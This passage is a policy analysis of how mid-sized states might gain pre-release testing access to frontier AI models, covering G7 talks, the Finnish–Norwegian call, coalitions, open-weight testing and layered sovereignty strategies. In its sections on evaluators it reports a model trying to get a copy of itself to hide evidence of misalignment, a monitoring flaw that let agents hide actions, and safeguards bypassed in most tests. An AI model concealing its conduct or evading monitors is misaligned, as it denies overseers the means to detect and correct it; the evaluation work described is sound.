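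Australia signed a memorandum with Britain in May 2026. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists the agreement's aims as sharing information on capabilities, risks and testing practice, conducting joint research and supporting the International Network. The overview doesn't mention unreleased models. It also describes the Australian institute as "currently being established", so Britain will supply most of the knowledge at first.

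#### Can a partner see findings on an unreleased model?

AISI can share its own methods with anyone, but its terms with the developer and its staff's reported non-disclosure agreements may forbid it to pass on results from testing an unreleased model. A memorandum with Australia cannot release AISI from a promise to Anthropic or OpenAI. AISI would have to ask the developer for permission unless the access terms already allow sharing with allies.

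The Claude 3.5 Sonnet case shows that a developer can agree to such a transfer, since Anthropic announced this one itself and evidently didn't object. But the recipient was Anthropic's home government, which could have asked for the model directly. There is no documented case in which AISI passed findings on an unreleased model to a third country.

Washington might also object to Britain's AISI briefing other governments. It would be odd to ask developers to keep a model from AISI until American testers had finished, and then let AISI share its findings with a dozen countries. Intelligence services similarly ask an ally before passing on its secrets. If AISI ignored such an expectation, it could lose access to the next model.

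Some useful information is easier to share. Suppose a model finds a flaw in software that hospitals use in both Britain and Australia. The flaw is not the AI developer's trade secret, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could warn its Australian counterpart and the software's maker without saying which model found it. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that cyber agencies already issue joint guidance across borders. Australia would gain time to repair its systems but learn little about the model's safeguards.

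Britain could make wider sharing possible by specifying in its access agreements which allied institutes may see a summary before release, what the summary may contain and how the institutes must protect it. A developer would be more likely to accept a short list of named readers than an open-ended right to share. This would help only in the weeks before release, since AISI often publishes its main findings soon afterwards.

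### The trusted partners discussed at the G7

In June 2026 allies tried to negotiate access with Washington. G7 leaders met at Évian four days after the American directive against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Three diplomatic sources told Reuters that the leaders discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban on foreign users. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that delegates raised the idea mainly with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, around the opening dinner. One source said the partners could be countries or companies.

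Under the proposal, partners would have used the models to strengthen their cyber defences, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The reports mention no right to evaluate a model before release or to publish results. For a government worried mainly about cyber-attacks, being able to use the models could still have been a good substitute for testing them before release, because a bank that can run Mythos on its own systems can see without a safety institute's help that it finds flaws. But a government that wanted to know whether the safeguards held, or whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, would have gained much less.

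French President Emmanuel Macron appealed to American commercial interests. He argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, and he expected progress on broadening access within weeks (Japan Today, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). His argument is reasonable, but buyers who want the best models have few alternatives.

Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that the summit produced no agreement on the scheme. The leaders' joint statement promised closer coordination and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess AI's effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs. Clubic also says Washington had rejected a separate exemption sought by Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, but it names no source, so it remains unclear whether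 the United States formally refused the request.

Two weeks after the summit, the Commerce Department lifted the directive, which removed the immediate reason for an exemption. According to Chatham House, Anthropic then said it was working with the US government to give more users, including international partners, access to Mythos 5. By September, Anthropic was saying something similar about Mythos 5.1.

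The phrase "trusted partner" remained in use in Washington. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes a programme of that name through which companies get the most advanced models before the public does. It is not established whether the programme grew out of the G7 talks or includes any foreign government.

The clearest case of the US giving an ally access was its reversal on the UK's AISI in October 2026. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* mentions no similar permission for Canada, Japan or Australia. The US appears to have settled the matter with the UK alone, and there is no published rule for how other allies could get the same treatment.

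Washington still forms groups of allies on AI. In November 2026, the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*. Members might eventually use such a group to discuss testing, but that is not its reported purpose.

The developers' home government decides who can take part in a scheme it runs. It can remove a member, or admit a country's banks but exclude its testing institute. Members also have some reason to keep the group small, because Washington will worry more about leaks as the group grows. Chatham House warns that a scheme for selected countries would increase fears of a cybersecurity gap between those countries and the rest.

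### What the institutes asked for in Seoul

A month after the summit, the institutes themselves made a more modest request. Kim Myuhng-joo, who heads South Korea's AI Safety Institute, said that the American restrictions had unsettled his foreign colleagues, and that delegates at a meeting in Seoul wanted earlier access to relevant US government information before Washington took similar action again (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*). Kim is the only source for this account. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a gathering of the Network in Seoul that month, probably the same one, at which members discussed evaluation tools and open problems in testing agents. It also announces the Network's first guidance document.

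With advance notice that a model was about to become unavailable, an institute could have finished its most important tests or warned the agencies that used the model. The United States could give such notice without handing over a model. The delegates' request also suggests that the Network had done little to help them in June. The American testing centre is a member and belongs to the department that issued the directive, yet its foreign colleagues apparently learned of the decision too late to prepare. The Network connects technical staff, and those in Washington may not have known either. Chatham House had observed a few weeks earlier that the Network was not designed for political action.

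### The Finnish–Norwegian call

The broadest joint demand was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched on 21 September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland published it. Twenty-two leaders, including two from Finland, had signed it, representing twenty countries and the European Commission.

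The signatories want companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for "qualified evaluators" to assess the risks. But they don't say who would make the testing mandatory or which evaluators qualify, and they don't claim access for their own governments. A company could hire a private evaluator such as METR, give it a suitable copy of the model and reasonably say that it had met the demand.

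The signatories' other requests ask governments for common standards, shared reports of serious incidents and "trusted evaluation" for countries in every region. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models reach certain levels of capability. A country without its own institute might gain more from trustworthy evaluation results than from access to a model it couldn't test.

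Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the call is not binding and doesn't set the technical thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea were not on the launch list, so only five of the Network's ten members had signed.

Australia had a particular reason to sign. Its government had learned of OpenAI's Medicare intrusion eleven days earlier, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that ministers used the incident to strengthen their case for joining. A joint call is also an easy way to respond to a scandal, and signing did not increase the Australian institute's small budget.

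Stubb would prefer an institution within the UN modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to the Greek news site Enikos, citing his interview with Politico. He wanted to leave the question open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of the UN connection. The nuclear agency's model does not transfer simply to early access to AI models. Its inspectors enter nuclear sites because states have agreed to inspections. An AI agency would need similar consent from the United States to inspect a laboratory in California, and the United States has not signed even the non-binding call.

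### Canada and the British presidency of the G20

In June 2026, policy advisers and advocates met at the British High Commission in Ottawa and discussed a coalition of middle powers, perhaps led by Canada. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that some wanted a new authority over AI companies, separate from the United States and China. The event's rules barred the reporter from naming most speakers. One speaker said that staff at several frontier developers wanted middle powers to step in because they did not trust the American government to act in good faith. Another said "nothing would happen" if the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development.

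These were experts' proposals, not Canadian government policy. As reported, they concerned guardrails in general and did not include a specific demand to test models before release. Carney had called for cooperation among middle powers at Davos earlier in the year, though one adviser in Ottawa saw little meaningful follow-up. Carney later signed the Finnish–Norwegian call. In the same week as the Ottawa event, he reportedly agreed at the G7 that the United States could lead an AI coalition, as the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had proposed. An American-led coalition might well produce good standards, but it would not change who decides on foreign access.

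Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Enikos quotes Støre as hoping that both the G7 and the British presidency will take up the call. It is unclear whether Britain plans to put testing access on the agenda. The host can choose topics and draft texts, but the G20 works by consensus and includes both the United States and China. Britain could probably get agreement on common methods or incident reports more easily than on a foreign tester's right to see American models. It would also be negotiating for others while its own access depended on Washington's goodwill.

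The arrangements differ in how close they come to pre-deployment testing access:

| Arrangement | What it provides or asks for | Access to unreleased models for government testers |
|---|---|---|
| International Network | Shared methods, joint tests, guidance | None known |
| UK–US memorandum, 2024 | Exchange of information, joint testing | Not promised, but the two institutes later tested such models together |
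| Australia–UK memorandum, 2026 | Exchange of information, joint research | Not mentioned in the official overview |
| Trusted-partner idea, June 2026 | Use of restricted American models for cyber defence | Not part of the reported idea; no agreement at the summit |
| Institutes' request in Seoul, July 2026 | Earlier information from Washington | Not requested |
| Finnish–Norwegian call, September 2026 | Testing before release, common standards, possibly a new institution | Requested for "qualified evaluators", not for governments as such |
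| Proposals heard in Ottawa, June 2026 | Guardrails and an authority over AI companies | Not specified |
| British G20 presidency, 2027 | Not established | Not established |

### Why acting together could help

A developer has good reason to prefer one foreign tester to many. One shared institute is less likely to leak than five separate ones, and the developer has to prepare only one secure copy of its model and answer one set of questions.

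A group of states can also make a bargain that no member could make alone. In the earlier example, granting access left the developer worse off by 4. Suppose that five smaller states each value early warning at only 3, which is too little to offset that loss. Together they value the warning at 15, so a deal with one shared tester creates a surplus of 11. If the developer and the group split the surplus equally, the developer gains 5.5, which requires an inducement of 9.5. Each state contributes 1.9 and is better off by 1.1.

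States can gain leverage in a similar way by combining their markets. Suppose a developer would lose 1 unit of value if it were excluded from one country and 4 if it accepted testing. It would rather leave that country than accept the test. If five such countries all made one shared test a condition of sale, the developer would lose 5 by leaving them and still 4 by accepting the test, so it would do better to admit the tester.

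The European Union already bargains as a group. The European Commission negotiated with Anthropic over Mythos, and OpenAI decided to give the Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a restricted model for cyber defence. Most European governments would have struggled to get either company's attention on their own. In May 2026 Anthropic also reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, so one briefing could inform regulators in many countries. Chatham House thinks a bloc can appeal to the interests it shares with AI companies in keeping customers' trust and avoiding a crisis that disrupts everyone. These appeals work better than a threat when the developer is undecided, but they do little if Washington has already told it to refuse.

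AISI is the obvious candidate to test models for several governments. Other governments could contribute money and send staff to London, where AISI is already doing the hard work of building cyber ranges. They would have to accept British decisions about which risks to test first. They would also need separate arrangements for their most sensitive tests, because few electricity companies would want to give a foreign institute a list of their weak points.

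### Why it is hard to hold a group together

In the example, each state is better off by 1.1 if all five pay. But if one state leaves and the others still share their warnings with it, it gains the full 3. The remaining four can still make a deal, at 2 each, so the first departure does little damage. If every state reasons this way, nobody pays. The economist Mancur Olson described this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He proposed giving contributors something that others don't receive.

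A testing group could give detailed results only to paying members. It could easily restrict a report on how a model's safeguards work, but an urgent warning would be much harder to withhold. If the group kept quiet about a flaw in hospital software to punish a neighbouring country for not paying, an attack using that flaw might spread to its own members' hospitals. The group could instead share urgent warnings with everyone and offer its members a say in what to test and places for their staff.

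A state that already has access has the most to lose by joining a coalition. Suppose early access is worth 10 to Britain. If siding with a coalition raised the chance of losing it by 20 percentage points, the expected loss would be 2, more than the 1.1 that membership brings in the example. Britain's reasons for not signing the September call at its launch are not established, but there was a political risk. Trump has said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to the Russian daily Kommersant. Burnham met him at the United Nations the day after the launch.

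But staying out of a coalition didn't protect Britain. Three days after the call, Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to keep new models from AISI. Britain risks less by joining other countries as its own access becomes less dependable. Clubic writes that several delegations at the G7 thought the reported refusal to grant Starmer an exemption strengthened the case for a multilateral arrangement.

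The possible members also want different things. Kenya, which helped write fraud tasks for the Network, needs testing capacity before it can make much use of a frontier model. European banks wanted to use Mythos, whatever happened to AISI. Australia is trying to attract data centres while planning to regulate the companies that would fill them. Estonia and Latvia signed the call but depend on American military support against Russia, which makes a long dispute with Washington especially dangerous for them. All of them can easily endorse "sufficient access" for evaluators, but they would find it much harder to agree on which product to ban if a developer refused, and for how long.

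Developers can take advantage of these differences by dealing with each country separately. In the market example, a developer that wins over two of the five countries reduces the cost of exclusion from 5 to 3. It then loses less by leaving the other three markets than by accepting the test. A research centre, free use of a model or early help for their banks might be enough to win over the two countries without testing access. Each government could reasonably prefer a certain benefit now to a share in an uncertain one later.

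Such offers already exist. OpenAI's partnerships with foreign governments have included data-centre projects in Norway, which helped to launch the September call, and the United Arab Emirates, which signed it. The Straits Times reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, travelled to California early in September to discuss collaborations with OpenAI's Sam Altman and other technology executives. Nothing suggests that the companies meant to divide a coalition, and the governments had ordinary reasons to talk to them. But each of these governments now has a relationship with OpenAI to protect if the group decides to put pressure on the company.

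Members could reduce the problem by borrowing a clause from trade agreements. Each would ask the developer to promise it any better testing terms that another member later receives. No government would then need to rush into a deal for fear of missing a better one. But a developer might refuse its first partner more firmly, knowing that it would have to extend the same terms to every member.

A smaller arrangement would be easier to start. Australia, Canada or Japan could pay to place a few staff at AISI. They would work under AISI's security rules and confidentiality terms, and could see unreleased models if the developer agreed. The developer would still deal only with AISI, and Britain would gain skilled people and some political support if Washington objected again. But the arrangement would still need American consent. The June directive applied to every foreign national, so an Australian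 secondee in London would have been no better placed than a tester in Canberra.

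## What a state can do without early access

A government that can learn most of what it needs without a developer's permission is better able to turn down a bad deal. In the earlier bargaining example, early access was worth 10 to the state, which had to offer an inducement worth 7 to get it. Suppose that testing after release and reading other institutes' reports already give the state 4 of those 10. Early access then adds only 6, the surplus shrinks from 6 to 2, and an equal split puts the inducement at 5. The state ends up with 5 instead of 3. If its alternatives were worth more than 6, the state would do better without any deal the developer would accept.

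### Testing on release day

The simplest alternative is to open an account on the day a model goes on sale and test it then. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the price at about $85 for one attempt by Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated network. An institute that already had a network like this could make ten attempts for about $850 and know the result within days.

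Testers with a public account can use only the version of a model that has all its safeguards. They can check whether the safeguards hold, for example against requests in a national language, but not what the model could do without them. A model that breaks into a network in AISI's tests may refuse to do so for a tester with an ordinary account. Testers who persist may also lose their accounts, because the automatic bans that OpenAI switched off for AISI would still apply to them.

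A state that tests only the public service also learns nothing about how the model behaved inside the company. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI shared information about internal incidents, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR wrote that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to evade detection. It considers that possibility impossible to check in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation, which doesn't include deep access to internal systems. On this point, a state that tests on release day is hardly worse off than an institute that gets the finished model three weeks early.

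The bigger drawback of testing after release is that attackers get the model on the same day as the tester. Private evaluators may have had it for weeks by then, as OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. Some models are also never released publicly. A government without an agreement could test Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but not the less heavily guarded Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

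### Open-weight models as a delayed sample

A government can test a model whose weights anyone can download without anyone's consent. It can remove the safeguards, retrain the model and inspect its internals, which is deeper access than most developers grant to AISI. The results show what every attacker can now use and roughly what the best closed models could do some months earlier, though they don't describe any closed model directly.

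AISI estimated that open models trail the leading closed models at cyber-attacks by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gave GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was then four months old. On a cyber range called "The Last Ones", it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has few such ranges. It also said the estimate does not predict how soon open models will match the leap it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

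Later estimates don't show the gap closing steadily. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind closed models in that field. The lag in general ability is shorter, an average of four months since January 2026 according to Epoch AI. Its previous figure, in *Open-weight models*, was about three months in October 2025. An institute that tested only open models would therefore be further behind on cyber than on most other subjects.

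Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) is more alarming. It reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyber exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic sells closed models in competition with Z.ai, which released GLM-5.3 in August. If Barry counted back from that date, his estimate would put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Both accounts can be right if GLM-5.3 can carry out the same kind of attack as Mythos Preview but less reliably.

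When a developer offers a model as a service before publishing the weights, governments get a little warning without having to bargain for it. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, whereas the strongest closed models finished six or seven times.

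Open models are cheap to run. AISI estimates that one attempt at the range costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But a government that wants to test a model against secret plans of its power grid needs its own machines, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI processors to run Kimi K3.

### Relying on other people's findings

Published evaluations are free to read, and AISI's sometimes appear within days of a model's announcement. But a government that relies on them depends on AISI getting access to the model. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, every country that reads its reports went without those findings too.

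The American centre, CAISSI, is less useful to outsiders. Before it stopped publishing, it assessed GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all Chinese models that another institute could have tested without permission. CAISI, as it was then called, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber-attacks when it was released, but well below the strongest closed American models. A foreign ministry would have learned more from a report on those American models.

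Private evaluators depend on developers in much the same way. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the group's evaluations of GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships, and its evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models as done without company involvement. A developer that grants access can still limit what the public reads. In a pilot at OpenAI in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary ten weeks after the work ended, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected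 its safeguards in use, but the evaluators had not verified this.

#### The four evaluators at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators and promised them "deep access". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, this access can include unfinished models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

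| Evaluator | Task | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss | Only models, documents and staff that OpenAI has approved |
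| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's terms are the best known. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman pledged in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher and objects that OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo meets and withhold information from it. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's objections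 rest on terms that Apollo published.

A mid-sized state could still learn more from these reports than from its own early test about the risk that a model might escape control, because the reports draw on the internal records that METR considers essential. They won't cover whether a model can break into a Canadian hospital. They will also be slow, since Apollo's four months end in mid-March 2027 if they began with the announcement. A government could pay a private evaluator to investigate the government's own concerns, but OpenAI would still decide what the evaluator saw.

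### Using a model and testing it

Most advice to states without a frontier developer is about securing the use of models. A customer's right to use a model doesn't include a copy with the safeguards removed, or permission to attack the model and publish the results. A government could be guaranteed use of a model and still have no chance to test it before release.

The two overlap in cyber defence, as they would have for the trusted partners discussed at the G7. Fasano and colleagues say that the organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which had access to Mythos Preview when the public did not, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. These organisations got their warning by using the model on real systems, without evaluating it.

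#### A strategy in layers

In their preprint *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) start from the American export controls of June 2026. They argue that access to frontier models has become part of national cyber defence, that the producing state can revoke that access within days, and that almost no one can train rival models. A cluster of 100,000 AI processors costs $3–5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, while Britain's most powerful AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts.

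They recommend several layers of protection instead. The first is a negotiated guarantee of access, similar to agreements on energy supply, with published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and remedies. The layers below it are domestic machines that can run models, stored copies of open-weight models, computing power shared with neighbours, trained people and ordinary cyber security. They also advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and to practise switching to the open model regularly. Their cost figures for four of the elements appear below, beside what each would do for a government's testers.

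| Element | Cost according to Woodward and Rogoyski | Use to testers |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic machines running models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Testing open models against secret systems |
| Control of data and legal power to audit AI systems in use | Modest, mainly legal and institutional | Inspection after deployment |
| Models adapted to national languages | Single-digit millions of dollars each | Practice in retraining models |
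| Evaluation and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The ability to test at all |

Woodward and Rogoyski call these figures indicative orders of magnitude, and some of their evidence on costs comes from consultants' web pages. The comparison would hold even if the figures were far off, because the most expensive item costs about a tenth as much as one frontier cluster. The evaluation figure is also consistent with AISI's budget of about $80 million a year.

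The guarantee needs little money, but it is the hardest layer for a state to secure alone. Although allied with the United States, Europe built its Galileo satellite navigation system because it did not fully trust American assurances about GPS. A promise about AI models would be just as easy to withdraw, but it could still help testers if it included advance notice of restrictions.

Governments can also restrict access to open-weight models. In July 2026, reports circulated that Washington was considering limits on access to Chinese open models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to store the weights themselves, because a government can close a download site as easily as it can cut off a service.

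#### Importing AI or building it together

Leicht proposes that governments negotiate the top layer with the developers through long-term framework agreements, which would supply the state directly and set guarantees and conditions for private companies' contracts. He considers ordinary subscriptions inadequate because young companies keep changing their prices and products. He also warns against national champions that build slightly weaker models, because they fail slowly and ministers who have paid for them are tempted to force hospitals and companies to use their models.

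Leicht's framework does not cover testing, but a clause on it would fit. A developer that supplied a whole economy for several years would have more to lose by refusing a test than Anthropic did when it kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI while working on GOV.UK. Washington could still overrule both the developer and the state. Leicht calls a complete cut-off a "nuclear option" that would destroy the exporting country's credibility for a long time. The controls of June 2026 came close to a complete cut-off, and within days the allies were asking to have their access restored. American officials may have concluded that a cut-off would harm the United States less than Leicht thinks.

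*Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, proposes that mid-sized economies escape their dependence on such imports by building frontier models together, starting with a small group. It notes that Mythos 5, the model Europe most wanted, was also the one that behaved alarmingly in AISI's tests in July. A customer has no say in how a developer trains or controls its models. In the proposed group, Sweden could contribute low-carbon electricity and researchers, and other members could contribute chips or data. Newer methods let data centres in different countries work on the same training run, so the partners would not need one enormous site.

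Their testers could then examine the partnership's own models at every stage of training, a level of access no state has secured from an American developer. But the partnership would first have to reach the frontier. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that nobody has shown the most promising methods working at the largest scale, and that Europe has about a tenth of the AI computing power operating in the United States. Even if the partnership built a good model, testing it would not show the partners what the next release from California could do. Attackers will use whichever model works best, so the partners would still want to test American ones.

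### Repairs or warning

RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, by three guest contributors, puts deployment ahead of the frontier. It argues that a near-frontier model is good enough for most work in factories, hospitals and shipping. It proposes that Britain and Canada buy AI jointly, share standards and try out military systems under realistic conditions. Canada's institute would work with AISI, but the testers would mainly check systems that the two countries intend to use.

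The AI-assisted attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords. Woodward and Rogoyski think a pound spent on the basic security of critical infrastructure almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent on training models. They don't compare security spending with early testing, which costs far less than training. But they suspect that AI already finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them, and in that case more warning would mostly add to the backlog of repairs.

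The argument for early access is that defenders can't prepare for something they haven't seen. Chatham House writes that most decision-makers without access to the strongest models lack the data, tools or networks to prepare for the next crisis. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders who can use the closed ones to prepare. Speed matters even after a fix exists, because *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that an open-weight model could be used to attack Firefox users before published fixes reached them.

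Much of that preparation time doesn't depend on early access. If AISI publishes a worrying result in the week of a model's release, other governments still have some months to prepare before a similar open model arrives. Three weeks of early access would add little to that. Early access matters more against attackers who can misuse the closed model from its first day. In 2025, for example, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used ordinary accounts to trick the company's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations.

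Early warning helps more when repairs are fast. Suppose a hospital group needs 60 days to install a fix, and a new model can find the flaw on its first day. Without warning, the group is exposed for 60 days. Three weeks' warning cuts that to 39 days. Halving the repair time cuts it to 30, and does so for every flaw, including those no tester would have found. Doing both cuts it to 9. The same warning therefore removes about a third of the exposure for a slow hospital group and 70% for a fast one.

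A government that has no testers and whose hospitals are slow to install fixes should therefore pay for repairs first and read what AISI publishes in the meantime. Britain already has the testers, so getting early access takes mainly diplomatic effort, and that access becomes more useful as its hospitals install fixes faster.
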